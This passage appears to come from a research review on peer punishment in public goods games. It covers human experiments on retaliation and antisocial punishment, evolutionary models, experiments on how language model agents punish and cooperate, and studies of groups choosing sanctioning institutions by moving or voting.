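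No single motive fits all of this evidence, and different motives call for different remedies. If each punishment token removed only one token from its target, rivals could not use punishment to get ahead of the people they punish, but deterrence would also weaken. In this game, cancelling a lone free rider's gain of 12 tokens takes four punishment tokens at three to one and twelve at one to one. Clearer instructions should reduce mistaken punishment but would not reduce revenge.

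### When targets can hit back

Nikiforakis (2008) tested what happens when punished players can retaliate in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Punished players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, partly for strategic reasons and partly to return the harm.

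*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) describes an early version of the experiment and shows how the breakdown happened. Groups of four played ten rounds with the same endowment and return as in the 16 cities. After the punishment stage, each member learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. Fixed groups contributed 8.4 tokens on average, compared with 3.5 without any punishment, but their contributions fell to 2.7 by the last round. In a control session with ordinary punishment, fixed groups averaged 14.8 tokens and still gave 12.5 in the last round. These numbers are rough because they come from six groups with retaliation and three without.

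Members punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though they had more free riding to punish. Punishment also worked less well, with only about 30% of targets then raising their contribution, compared with 78% to 89% in the earlier experiment.

Retaliation gives cooperators a reason not to punish. Suppose that each punishment token removes three tokens from its target, and that targets retaliate with one punishment token for every four they receive. A punisher then loses an average of 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 tokens for each token spent on punishment, compared with 1 token without retaliation. This added loss worsens the second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators leave punishment to others.

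Kamei and Tabero (2025) found a milder effect in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. In their experiment, 336 students played for 15 rounds, either as individuals or in teams of three that made joint decisions. Punishment with the possibility of retaliation stopped contributions from declining among individuals, but it did not significantly raise average contributions or earnings for individuals or teams. The experiment did not test punishment without retaliation, so it cannot show how much retaliation reduced the benefit of punishment.

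Targets retaliated about as strongly against people who had punished low contributors as against people who had punished high contributors. Retaliation therefore did not discourage punishment of high contributors more than punishment of low contributors. The teams' chat messages about their decisions linked retaliation to emotions such as anger at being fined.

### What hiding the punisher's identity cures

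If targets cannot see who punished them, they cannot be sure of retaliating against the right person. This removes much of the risk that discouraged cooperators from punishing in the experiments by Nikiforakis, but a free rider can still guess that the highest contributor was responsible. Anonymity also does not prevent punishment that comes from rivalry, error or dislike of generous members. Punishers in all 16 cities were anonymous, and antisocial punishment still cancelled the benefit of punishment in several of them.

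Anonymity also protects people who punish unfairly. Kamei and Putterman instead let members punish one another for how they had punished or for failing to punish. Cooperation and earnings rose when everyone could see the full history of who had punished whom and any member could punish any other. Andrighetto and colleagues gave members permanent identification numbers and allowed counter-punishment. They found no sign that it lowered cooperation compared with earlier experiments that did not allow it. Communication raised cooperation in their games, as it did in the large online experiment described in the previous section.

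Retaliation did the most damage in the games run by Nikiforakis, where targets knew who had punished them but other members could not step in. Identification numbers also changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation for punishing fairly. A designer who cannot provide a full public record probably does better to hide punishers' identities completely.

### When every kind of punishment can evolve

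Many mathematical models in which punishment promotes cooperation let only cooperators punish, and only free riders be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction. In their model, each player contributes, free rides or opts out. Players who opt out ("loners") receive a fixed payoff, which is more than they would earn in a group of free riders but less than in a group of contributors. After the game, players can give up some of their payoff to punish contributors, free riders, loners or any combination. The three actions and eight punishment rules make 24 strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

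Without punishment, the population cycles between strategies. Free riders earn more than contributors and replace them. Once everyone free rides, loners, who opt out, earn more and take over. A few contributors who find one another then earn more than the loners, and the cycle restarts. If only contributors can punish, and they can punish only free riders, the population tends to settle at the cooperative stage because free riders can no longer invade.

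Punishment in this model protects whatever behaviour is already common, so with all 24 strategies the population can get stuck just as easily in a state without cooperation. Loners who punish contributors keep contributors from returning, and free riders who punish loners keep loners out. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations of costs and benefits. Cooperation was 34% without punishment, 87% when only contributors could punish free riders, and 34% with all 24 strategies. With all 24, it stayed below half in more than 98% of the combinations.

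Rand and Nowak also tested a prediction of the model in an online experiment. People who opted out of one game punished high contributors more when they then played a compulsory one. This supports the model, but Rand and Nowak acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

The result depends on how the model organises punishment. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) also allowed every strategy and found that coordinated punishment of free riders can emerge, although antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how stable it is. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) modelled groups whose members contribute to a common punishment fund, and found that punishment evolves and promotes cooperation.

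All these models describe populations in which successful strategies spread, for instance because members copy whoever earns most. They apply less to a group whose members never change their strategies. But they show that an experimenter who lets only cooperators punish rules out by assumption the main way punishment fails.

### Three diagnostics and a worked example

A designer can detect these problems, in groups of people or of language model agents, with three numbers that can be calculated using only a record of who contributed what and who punished whom.

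- The *misdirected share* is the fraction of all punishment tokens that land on members who contributed more than the group's average.
- The *punishment slope* is the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed. It should be clearly negative.
- The *retaliation correlation* compares the punishment each member receives in one round with the punishment that member gives in the next. A positive value is a sign of revenge.

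The slope comes from an ordinary regression, in which c<sub>i</sub> is a member's contribution, p<sub>i</sub> is the total number of punishment tokens that member receives, and a bar marks the group's average:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

Suppose four members, A to D, play two rounds of the game played in the 16 cities and contribute the same amounts in both. In round 1, A gives three punishment tokens to D, B gives two to D and one to C, and D gives one each to A and C. In round 2, D gives three tokens to A and two to B, C gives one to A, and A gives two to D.

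| Member | Contribution in each round | Punishment received, round 1 | Punishment given, round 2 | Punishment received, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The average contribution is 10, so A and B are above average. Together they receive one of the eight punishment tokens in round 1, so the misdirected share is 12.5%. Two of the eight tokens are antisocial under the definition used by Herrmann and colleagues, because D also punished C, who gave more than D but less than the average. A designer should therefore decide in advance which measure to report.

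The slope in round 1 is −50/250 = −0.20. Contributing one more token costs a member a net 0.6 tokens. It also saves 0.2 punishment tokens, each of which would have removed three tokens, so it saves 0.6. At this slope contributing exactly breaks even, and a steeper one would make it pay. More generally, if r is the marginal per capita return and k is the number of tokens that one punishment token removes, contributing pays when

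$$\text{slope} < -\frac{1 - r}{k}$$

This assumes that the slope describes what would happen to a member who changed their contribution. The slope must also be calculated from the total punishment each member receives, because analyzing each pair of punisher and target separately gives a slope only a third as steep in a group of four.

In round 2, members contribute the same amounts and again spend eight punishment tokens, so group earnings are identical. But A and B now receive six of the eight tokens (75%), and the slope is 30/250 = +0.12. Each extra token contributed now brings a loss of 0.36 tokens on top of the usual 0.6. A designer who looked only at contributions, group earnings and total punishment would miss the reversal.

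The retaliation correlation between the two rounds is 0.93, mostly because D received five tokens and then gave five to the two members who had punished D most. Four members are too few to rule out chance, so a designer should calculate each number for every run and compare the averages across runs. A positive correlation can also arise without revenge, for example if free riders both attract punishment and like to punish, so Herrmann and colleagues took contributions into account when they tested for revenge. Regrouping members every round, as in Haifa, is another check.

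A slope near zero can also mean either that members punish at random or that they punish both the highest and the lowest contributors and the two effects cancel. A graph of punishment against the gap between the target's and the punisher's contributions distinguishes these cases, because random punishment gives a flat line and enforcement of a middling norm gives a V. Herrmann and colleagues have published their data, so a designer can calculate the same figures for all 16 cities and use them as a human benchmark.

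## Testing peer punishment among language model agents

Peer punishment can keep a population of agents cooperative only if agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others, direct that punishment at free riders, and contribute more when they risk being punished. Many models do give up payoff to punish, but researchers know much less about whom agents punish in a group and have hardly tested whether contributions rise as a result. The models in these experiments date from mid-2025 or earlier, so researchers can use the results to decide what to check in a newer model, but not to predict how it will behave.

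### Do agents pay to punish?

Most models punish readily when a prompt describes a single clear offence. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave ten models two such tasks and ran each task 100 times per model. In one, the model has given 50 points, which were doubled, to a partner who gave nothing. In the other, the model observes one participant take points from another, and the taker gains 30 while the victim loses 50. In both tasks, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender, or do nothing. The prompts set no goal and describe future interaction as uncertain.

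The ten models come from five families, each with one version that answers directly and one that reasons at length before answering. The table gives counts out of 100 trials. Its last column shows how often each model contributed in a one-round public goods game.

| Model | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a taker | Contributed to the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 96 |
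| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96 | 100 | 64 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking (reasoning) | 57 | 59 | 0 |

The reasoning versions punished the ungenerous partner less often in all five families. They punished the taker less often in three families and slightly more often in two. Still, every reasoning model except o1 punished in more than half of the trials in both tasks, although punishing could only lower its own score. An agent trying only to maximize its own points would not punish, but the prompts did not tell the models to maximize their points. Agents told to maximize their earnings may punish much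 less.

GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 trials and the ungenerous partner in only 13, although punishing cost the same in both tasks. The model may treat taking as worse than failing to give, or it may be more willing to punish on someone else's behalf than on its own. The tasks differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A free rider in a public goods game is more like the partner who gives nothing, so the lower figure is the better guide for someone designing a sanctioning institution.

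Li and Shirado also asked each model for the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner if refusing left both with nothing. The averages ranged from 7 to 28 points. Most models would therefore let a partner keep at least 75 points before giving up their own share to punish, which is hard to reconcile with their severity towards the taker.

Agents also punish unfair splits between strangers, often more strictly than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents running on four models. One player divided 30 points with another. An onlooker with 10 points could accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did.

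People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The agents' punishment rate jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then stayed about as high up to 20–10, as if any unequal split deserved punishment. Price generally affected the agents less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more like people than the other two models did.

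In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues removed a question that asked participants to rate their emotions. Participants punished more when they were asked the question, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. Asking agents about their emotions to find out why they punish may therefore change how often they punish.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave a similar task to five models and 54 people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal splits almost regardless of the cost to itself, while a small version of Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. These differences are large enough that results from one model family don't reliably predict how another will behave.

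Punishing regardless of cost would lose a group many tokens in a public goods game. If the multiplier is 1.6 and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, that token has to bring in nearly seven extra tokens in contributions to make up for the group's loss. An agent that punishes a member for contributing 19 tokens out of 20 can bring in only one extra token per round, so the group needs seven rounds to recover. In any shorter game, a person who doesn't punish the missing token leaves the group better off.

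In all these tasks, agents choose between punishing and doing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let agents pay to reward one another, and a later section covers whether agents prefer rewarding or punishing.

### Why punishing once does not show that punishment works

In a one-shot task, the offender is only a sentence in the prompt, so nobody can respond to the punishment. The task therefore measures an agent's willingness to punish but not the effect of punishment. The agent is also the only one who can punish, whereas in a group it could leave the punishing to others, as second-order free riders do.

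Agents that are willing to punish must also spend enough in total to cancel the free rider's gain. In the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities, this takes four punishment tokens when there is only one free rider. If the three contributors spend one token each, the free rider still earns more than it would by contributing. A task in which agents only choose whether to punish would record a punishment rate of 100% for these three, even though they spent too little.

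The penalties in Li and Shirado's tasks are too weak to deter an offender who cares only about points. The partner saves 50 points by giving nothing and loses 30 if punished. The taker gains 30 points and loses 30 if punished, so even a taker who was certain to be punished would break even.

A model that punishes others may not contribute itself. DeepSeek-R1 contributed in none of its 100 public goods trials, yet it punished the ungenerous partner in 79 trials and the taker in all 100. Four such agents might fine one another for behaviour they all share. Unless the fines changed that behaviour, the group would end up poorer than if nobody could punish.

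Li and Shirado ran a repeated game with ten rounds and no punishment stage. A group of four could gain at most 4,000 points from cooperating. Groups of GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 on average, and groups of o1 agents gained 740. Punishment could have added almost nothing to the GPT-4o groups' gains. The o1 groups could have gained much more, but o1 was the model least willing to punish a partner who gave nothing.

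Prompting can create the same problem within one model. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to reason in five or six steps before answering, its contribution rate in the one-round game fell by about 60%. They did not repeat the punishment tasks with this instruction, so it is unclear whether asking agents to think before acting would also make fewer of them punish.

### Whom do agents punish in a group?

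Teo gives the most detailed evidence on whom agents punish. Groups of four agents played the same game as the people in the 16 cities, with the same three-to-one punishment. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and each condition had 24 groups.

The table gives final-round contributions in tokens, followed by two of the diagnostics from the previous section, the punishment slope and the retaliation correlation. The punishment slope is positive when high contributors receive more punishment.

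| Parameters (billions) | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
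| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Agents based on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters mainly punished high contributors. The 1.5- and 14-billion agents did so from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. The 7-billion agents punished low contributors at first and high contributors later. Only the 32-billion agents punished low contributors throughout.

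Before any punishment, a member gives up 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. At a slope of 0.62, an extra token contributed also attracts punishment that removes about 1.9 tokens, so contributing costs about four times as much as it would without punishment. Among the largest agents, where the slope was −0.25, an extra token contributed avoided a loss of 0.75 tokens, so punishment made contributing slightly better than withholding.

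Teo suggests that the agents with positive slopes target the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. These agents may also have misunderstood the task. The prompt lists each member's contribution and asks for a number from 0 to 10 beside each name. A weak model would produce a positive slope just by writing larger numbers beside larger contributions. The first-round slope of 1.41 at 1.5 billion parameters fits this explanation, since it means that each of the three other members assigned a contributor about half a point more for every extra token. An experimenter could test this by telling agents that the points are rewards. If the slope stayed the same, the agents would be copying the pattern of the numbers instead of choosing whom to punish.

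The slopes also change direction from one size to the next and shift substantially with the wording of the prompt, so Teo treats them as a secondary finding that needs replication. The program counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment, so the recorded amount of punishment is a lower bound. Unreadable answers scattered at random would also pull every slope towards zero in proportion to their number, although Teo argues that the slopes are hardly affected. Such answers would not turn a negative slope into a positive one.

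A designer can learn very little from the near-zero retaliation correlations, because the agents apparently were not told when they had been punished. The punishment prompt in Teo's appendix lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier rounds or any punishment the agent has received. People in the 16 cities knew when they had been punished, though not by whom. Ecosyste.ms' *Public Goods Game (PGG) Benchmark* describes an open-source benchmark that allows players to retaliate, which makes it a better starting point for studying revenge among agents.

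Evidence on whom larger models punish is mostly anecdotal. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played a ten-round public goods game with punishment. One DeepSeek-V3 agent decided to punish a member who had contributed 10 tokens when the others had contributed 12 to 15, reasoning that spending one token to remove three was a worthwhile investment. The target was the lowest contributor, but the shortfall was small, much like that in the 16–14 splits that agents punished in the one-shot tasks.

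### Do contributions rise?

In Teo's experiment, the agents' final-round contributions were lower at every size when punishment was available, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo compares this with people, whose contributions rose by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2.

That comparison makes the agents look worse than they should. Without punishment, people had nearly stopped contributing by the last round, while the agents still gave between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20, so only the 32-billion-parameter agents could have raised their contributions by 12 tokens. Punishment also did not significantly raise contributions in five of the 16 cities, so a lack of response would not be unique to agents. Neither point explains why the agents' contributions fell.

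More seriously, the agents may not have known about the punishment when they decided how much to contribute. The contribution prompts in Teo's appendix explain the pot, the group and the number of rounds, but none mentions punishment. The earnings in the sample record of earlier rounds match the payoff formula exactly, with no fines subtracted. If agents in the punishment condition read these prompts, the threat of punishment could not have deterred them. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments with people, the threat was a large part of the effect, since contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible.

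This would explain why the 32-billion agents did not contribute more even though punishment made it worthwhile. In a separate test, Teo told these agents what the others would contribute, and they gave roughly half a token more for each extra token the others gave. Since they could evidently adjust to information in their prompt, the simplest explanation is that the prompt contained no warning about fines.

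Teo also gave the same sanction four different names to find out whether the word itself discouraged contributions. These are the average final-round contributions:

| Parameters (billions) | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
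| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Of the four names for the sanction, "punishment" was the harshest, but it produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes. Teo concludes that agents contributed less because of the sanction's economic cost, not its name.

The table also shows that the main result is uncertain. At 14 billion parameters, changing the name moved contributions by 4.8 tokens, about twice the largest fall that Teo reports from adding punishment. Teo gives no margins of error for these averages. Chance alone probably does not explain the fall, because 15 of the 16 averages with a sanction are below the average without one, although the four in each row are compared with the same baseline. If the agents' records showed earnings after fines, the agents may have seen that contributing led to low earnings without knowing why, and contributed less. A fairer test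 would describe the punishment stage in the contribution prompt and show in each agent's record how many tokens it had lost to fines.

### When agents know that others can punish

The prompt in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) warned agents that others might punish them. The agents played a donor game, in which they meet in random pairs and one agent, the donor, decides how much of its resources to give up. The recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet again, but the donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, and what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before. Donors can therefore refuse to help agents who were ungenerous to others.

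Twelve agents played twelve rounds, each aiming to finish with as many units as possible. The richest six survived into the next generation. Six new agents replaced the rest, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations. In the version with punishment, a donor could also spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

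Allowing punishment raised average final resources among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, lowered them substantially among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and barely changed them among GPT-4o agents. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Over five runs of each model, that is roughly 1,000 punishments by Gemini agents and four or five by Claude agents.

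Gemini agents lost out because each punishment destroys three units for every unit the punisher spends. Claude agents almost never punished, so the punishments themselves cannot explain their gain. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them more generous, which is ideally how punishment should work.

But the gain could also be due to chance. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs without punishment, so punishment can have added at most two successes. Average donations in the first generation were 50% to 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of early generosity for cooperation to grow. With only five runs, the effect of a few more generous opening strategies could be mistaken for a benefit of punishment.

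Punishment is also easier to target in the donor game than in a public goods game, because a donor deals with one recipient at a time and can withhold help from that recipient alone. The result is therefore more relevant to agents that trade in pairs than to agents that contribute to a common pool.

Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether communication helps in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. They never ran the game without punishment, so their results don't show what punishment adds. With a multiplier of 1.6, letting each agent send a one-word message before playing raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Higher contributions always raise a group's total earnings in this game, so the loss must have come from heavier punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became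 targets for exploitation and punishment.

The size of that loss is uncertain, because groups in another part of the study averaged 211.7 tokens under what appear to be the same conditions as the silent groups. Still, the result suggests that the benefits of chat among people may not carry over to every message channel between agents. People in the large online experiment by Alsobay and colleagues could discuss what deserved punishment and who should deliver it. An agent limited to a single word can promise cooperation but has little room to agree with others on either question.

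### Agents that follow an assigned punishment strategy

A designer can also instruct agents to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this with eight agents running on Llama 3 70B. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill equally, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

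- A *cooperator-punisher* orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who does not.
- An *easy-going cooperator* orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A *reluctant cooperator* orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it, then switches to the cheap one.
- A *moralist* orders the cheap meal and punishes both those who order the expensive one and those who fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent A compared its payoff π<sub>A</sub> with the payoff π<sub>B</sub> of a randomly chosen agent B, and copied B's strategy with probability

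$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}$$

Equal payoffs give a probability of 50%, and a three-point lead for B gives 95%. When the experimenters set the harm to the target at three or six times the punisher's own loss, reluctant cooperators disappeared and punishing strategies took over. When the model set both amounts, reluctant cooperators took over instead, probably because the punishments it chose were too mild.

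The agents always chose the meal their strategy required and punished very reliably, which is useful to a designer who wants dependable enforcers. But the experiment does not show that punishment persuades agents to cooperate, because the prompt instructed reluctant cooperators to give in when punished and a formula determined which strategies spread. Each combination of starting strategies and penalties also ran only once. The clearest practical lesson is to fix penalty sizes in the rules, since the model did not choose deterrent penalties by itself.

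### Punishment without a shared rule

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fish from a common stock and starve if they catch too little. The agents had to learn from experience how their choices affected their earnings. They could give up some of their own earnings to punish one another, see how well others were doing, and vote each round on a rule for everyone.

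When Gupta and colleagues tested simple programmed agents, switching off punishment in round 15 made the stock collapse sooner. In their runs with language model agents, they removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both, but always left punishment in place.

Groups with neither the vote nor the information lasted an average of 16.2 out of a possible 50 rounds before the stock ran out or an agent starved. Groups with the vote alone lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if the agents began with selfish instructions. Being able to punish was not enough to keep these groups going, and a common rule often helped more.

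The benefit of voting depended on the model. With the vote alone, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B. Members voted only on how much to fish, so the results don't show whether punishment works better when members have chosen it. Most of the evidence on that question comes from people.

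## Letting people choose their sanctioning institution

A designer can impose an institution on a population or let its members choose one, either by moving to a group whose rules they like or by voting on rules that bind everyone. People who choose to live with punishment usually cooperate well, but this alone is weak evidence that choosing matters. Cooperative people may be more likely to choose punishment, and the same punishment might have worked as well if a designer had imposed it.

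### Moving between institutions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran the best-known experiment on moving in 2006, and Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes it in detail. It had 84 participants in seven populations of 12. Each population stayed together for 30 rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Everyone chose, at the same time, between a sanctioning institution and a sanction-free institution.
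2. Everyone played a public goods game with the people who had made the same choice, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6.
3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning institution saw one another's contributions and could spend these tokens on three-to-one punishment or one-for-one reward. Members of the sanction-free institution simply kept them.

After the round, everyone saw what each person in both institutions had contributed and earned, listed in random order without names. They could switch institutions in the next round for free.

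Each member earns 52 tokens per round when everyone in the institution contributes everything and 40 when everyone contributes nothing, regardless of the institution's size. But the gain from free riding grows with group size, so a sanctioning institution that attracts new members also gives each member a stronger reason to free ride.

In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the sanctioning institution. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens compared with 7.3) but earned less (38.1 compared with 44.4) because they punished so heavily. Free riders earned 49.7 tokens in the sanction-free institution and 30.2 in the sanctioning one. Unsurprisingly, the sanction-free institution had more free riders in the second round.

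But free riders do well only while others contribute. Contributions in the sanction-free institution collapsed, and from the fifth round on, people who contributed at least 15 tokens in the sanctioning institution earned more than free riders in the sanction-free one. By the last round, 93% of participants chose the sanctioning institution. They contributed 19.3 tokens on average, compared with 3.2 in the sanction-free institution.

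People raised their contribution in about 80% of moves into the sanctioning institution, and in 27% they went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. They lowered their contribution in about 71% of moves out. Cooperative people gathering in one institution therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the two.

A small minority paid for most of the early enforcement. In the first round, 13% of participants chose the sanctioning institution, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished somebody. Many later arrivals copied them, and 63% always punished as soon as they joined. With more punishers and fewer free riders, the cost to each punisher fell. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who did not, so the second-order free-rider problem had almost disappeared.

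### An exact replication in seven laboratories

Seven populations from one laboratory are a small basis for such a strong conclusion. Lo Iacono and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions, translated where necessary. They recruited 1,008 people in seven European cities, with 12 populations of 12 in each. Before collecting data, they registered three criteria and counted a laboratory as a successful replication only if it met all of them in the final round:

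- *Choice*: a majority chose sanctions in significantly more than half of the populations, and at least 75% of all participants did so.
- *Contributions*: average contributions were significantly higher in the sanctioning institution.
- *Earnings*: average earnings were significantly higher in the sanctioning institution.

The statistical tests treated each population as one observation. In the original experiment, a single population with a large enough opposite result could have made a test fail. With 12 populations, a test could still succeed if as many as four had opposite results.

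In the table, the last two columns give averages for the sanctioning institution first and the sanction-free institution second.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, round 1 | Chose sanctions, round 30 | Contributions, round 30 | Earnings, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
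| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

Five laboratories met all three criteria. Oxford failed on choice and earnings, and Warsaw failed on earnings alone. All seven met the contributions criterion.

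Under the payoff formula, members earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 times their average contribution when nobody punishes, so Oxford's sanctioning members would have earned about 48.6 tokens in the last round without punishment. They actually earned 42.6, so punishment was still reducing earnings by about 6 tokens per member. The loss was about 5 tokens in Warsaw and less than 2 in each of the other five cities. People in Oxford and Warsaw had accepted sanctions and contributed much more under them, but the threat of punishment alone was not yet enough to sustain those contributions.

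The initial aversion to sanctions did not replicate. In every laboratory, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round, and in Valencia and Zurich the majority was statistically significant. Most of the new populations never showed the reluctance that the original ones had to overcome, so a designer cannot assume that people will avoid an institution because it allows punishment.

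The early losses did replicate. Before round 5, members of the sanctioning institution earned 3.4 to 7.8 tokens less per round than members of the sanction-free one. After round 5, they earned more on average in every city, though in Valencia the advantage became clear only after round 10. Someone who always chose sanctions would have needed about three of the later rounds to recover the early loss in Zurich, but at least eleven in Bologna. A population that stays together for only ten rounds could easily earn less by choosing sanctions.

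The final-round comparison calls for caution because only five of Zurich's 144 participants were still in the sanction-free institution in round 30, so at least seven of its 12 populations had nobody there. The reported test results are possible only if the comparison substitutes some value for the empty institutions. This may also explain why Gürerk gives the original experiment's final contribution without sanctions as 0 tokens and Lo Iacono and colleagues give it as 3.2. The gap between the institutions is large either way, but anyone who reuses the criteria should decide in advance how to handle empty institutions.

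All seven cities are in Europe, because the pandemic forced the researchers to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. None is like Athens or Muscat, where Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators heavily. Lo Iacono and colleagues cite similar experiments in Germany and Turkey that support the original findings, but these used somewhat different settings and shared authors with the original study.

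### Choosing by vote

If people vote on a sanctioning institution, those who disagree with the result are still bound by it, whereas people who can move between institutions can leave. Voting also keeps free riders in the group, where the others can punish them.

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, let groups decide whether to add rewards or punishment to a public goods game. Groups cooperated more under an institution when they had chosen it than when the experimenters imposed it. They typically voted for rewards, although punishment was better at sustaining cooperation.

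People who can move between rewards and punishment also start with rewards, but some later switch to punishment. Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2017), in *When to Leave the Carrots for the Sticks*, ran 13 populations of 12 people for 30 rounds. Six populations chose between punishment and no sanctions, and most of their members moved to punishment, as in the original experiment. The other seven chose between punishment and rewards. Almost everyone started with rewards, and the share choosing rewards reached about 90% by round 15. Some people then began moving to punishment, led by full contributors who had received little reward. These newcomers contributed almost everything from the start and hardly ever punished anyone.

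The people who left the reward institution gave up some income. Each token spent on reward added three to the recipient's earnings, so two people who spent all 20 of their sanction tokens on each other received 60 tokens each, almost twice what they could earn by cooperating fully in the public goods game. Average earnings therefore stayed higher in the reward institution even as contributions there declined. Designers could draw opposite conclusions from this experiment depending on whether they care about contributions or members' total income.

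Voters can also choose who enforces the rules. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (Fehr and Williams, 2018) describes a 2014 experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran in which groups chose by vote between informal punishment by members and formal sanctions. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) lists that experiment among several in which sanctions raised contributions more when members had voted for them.

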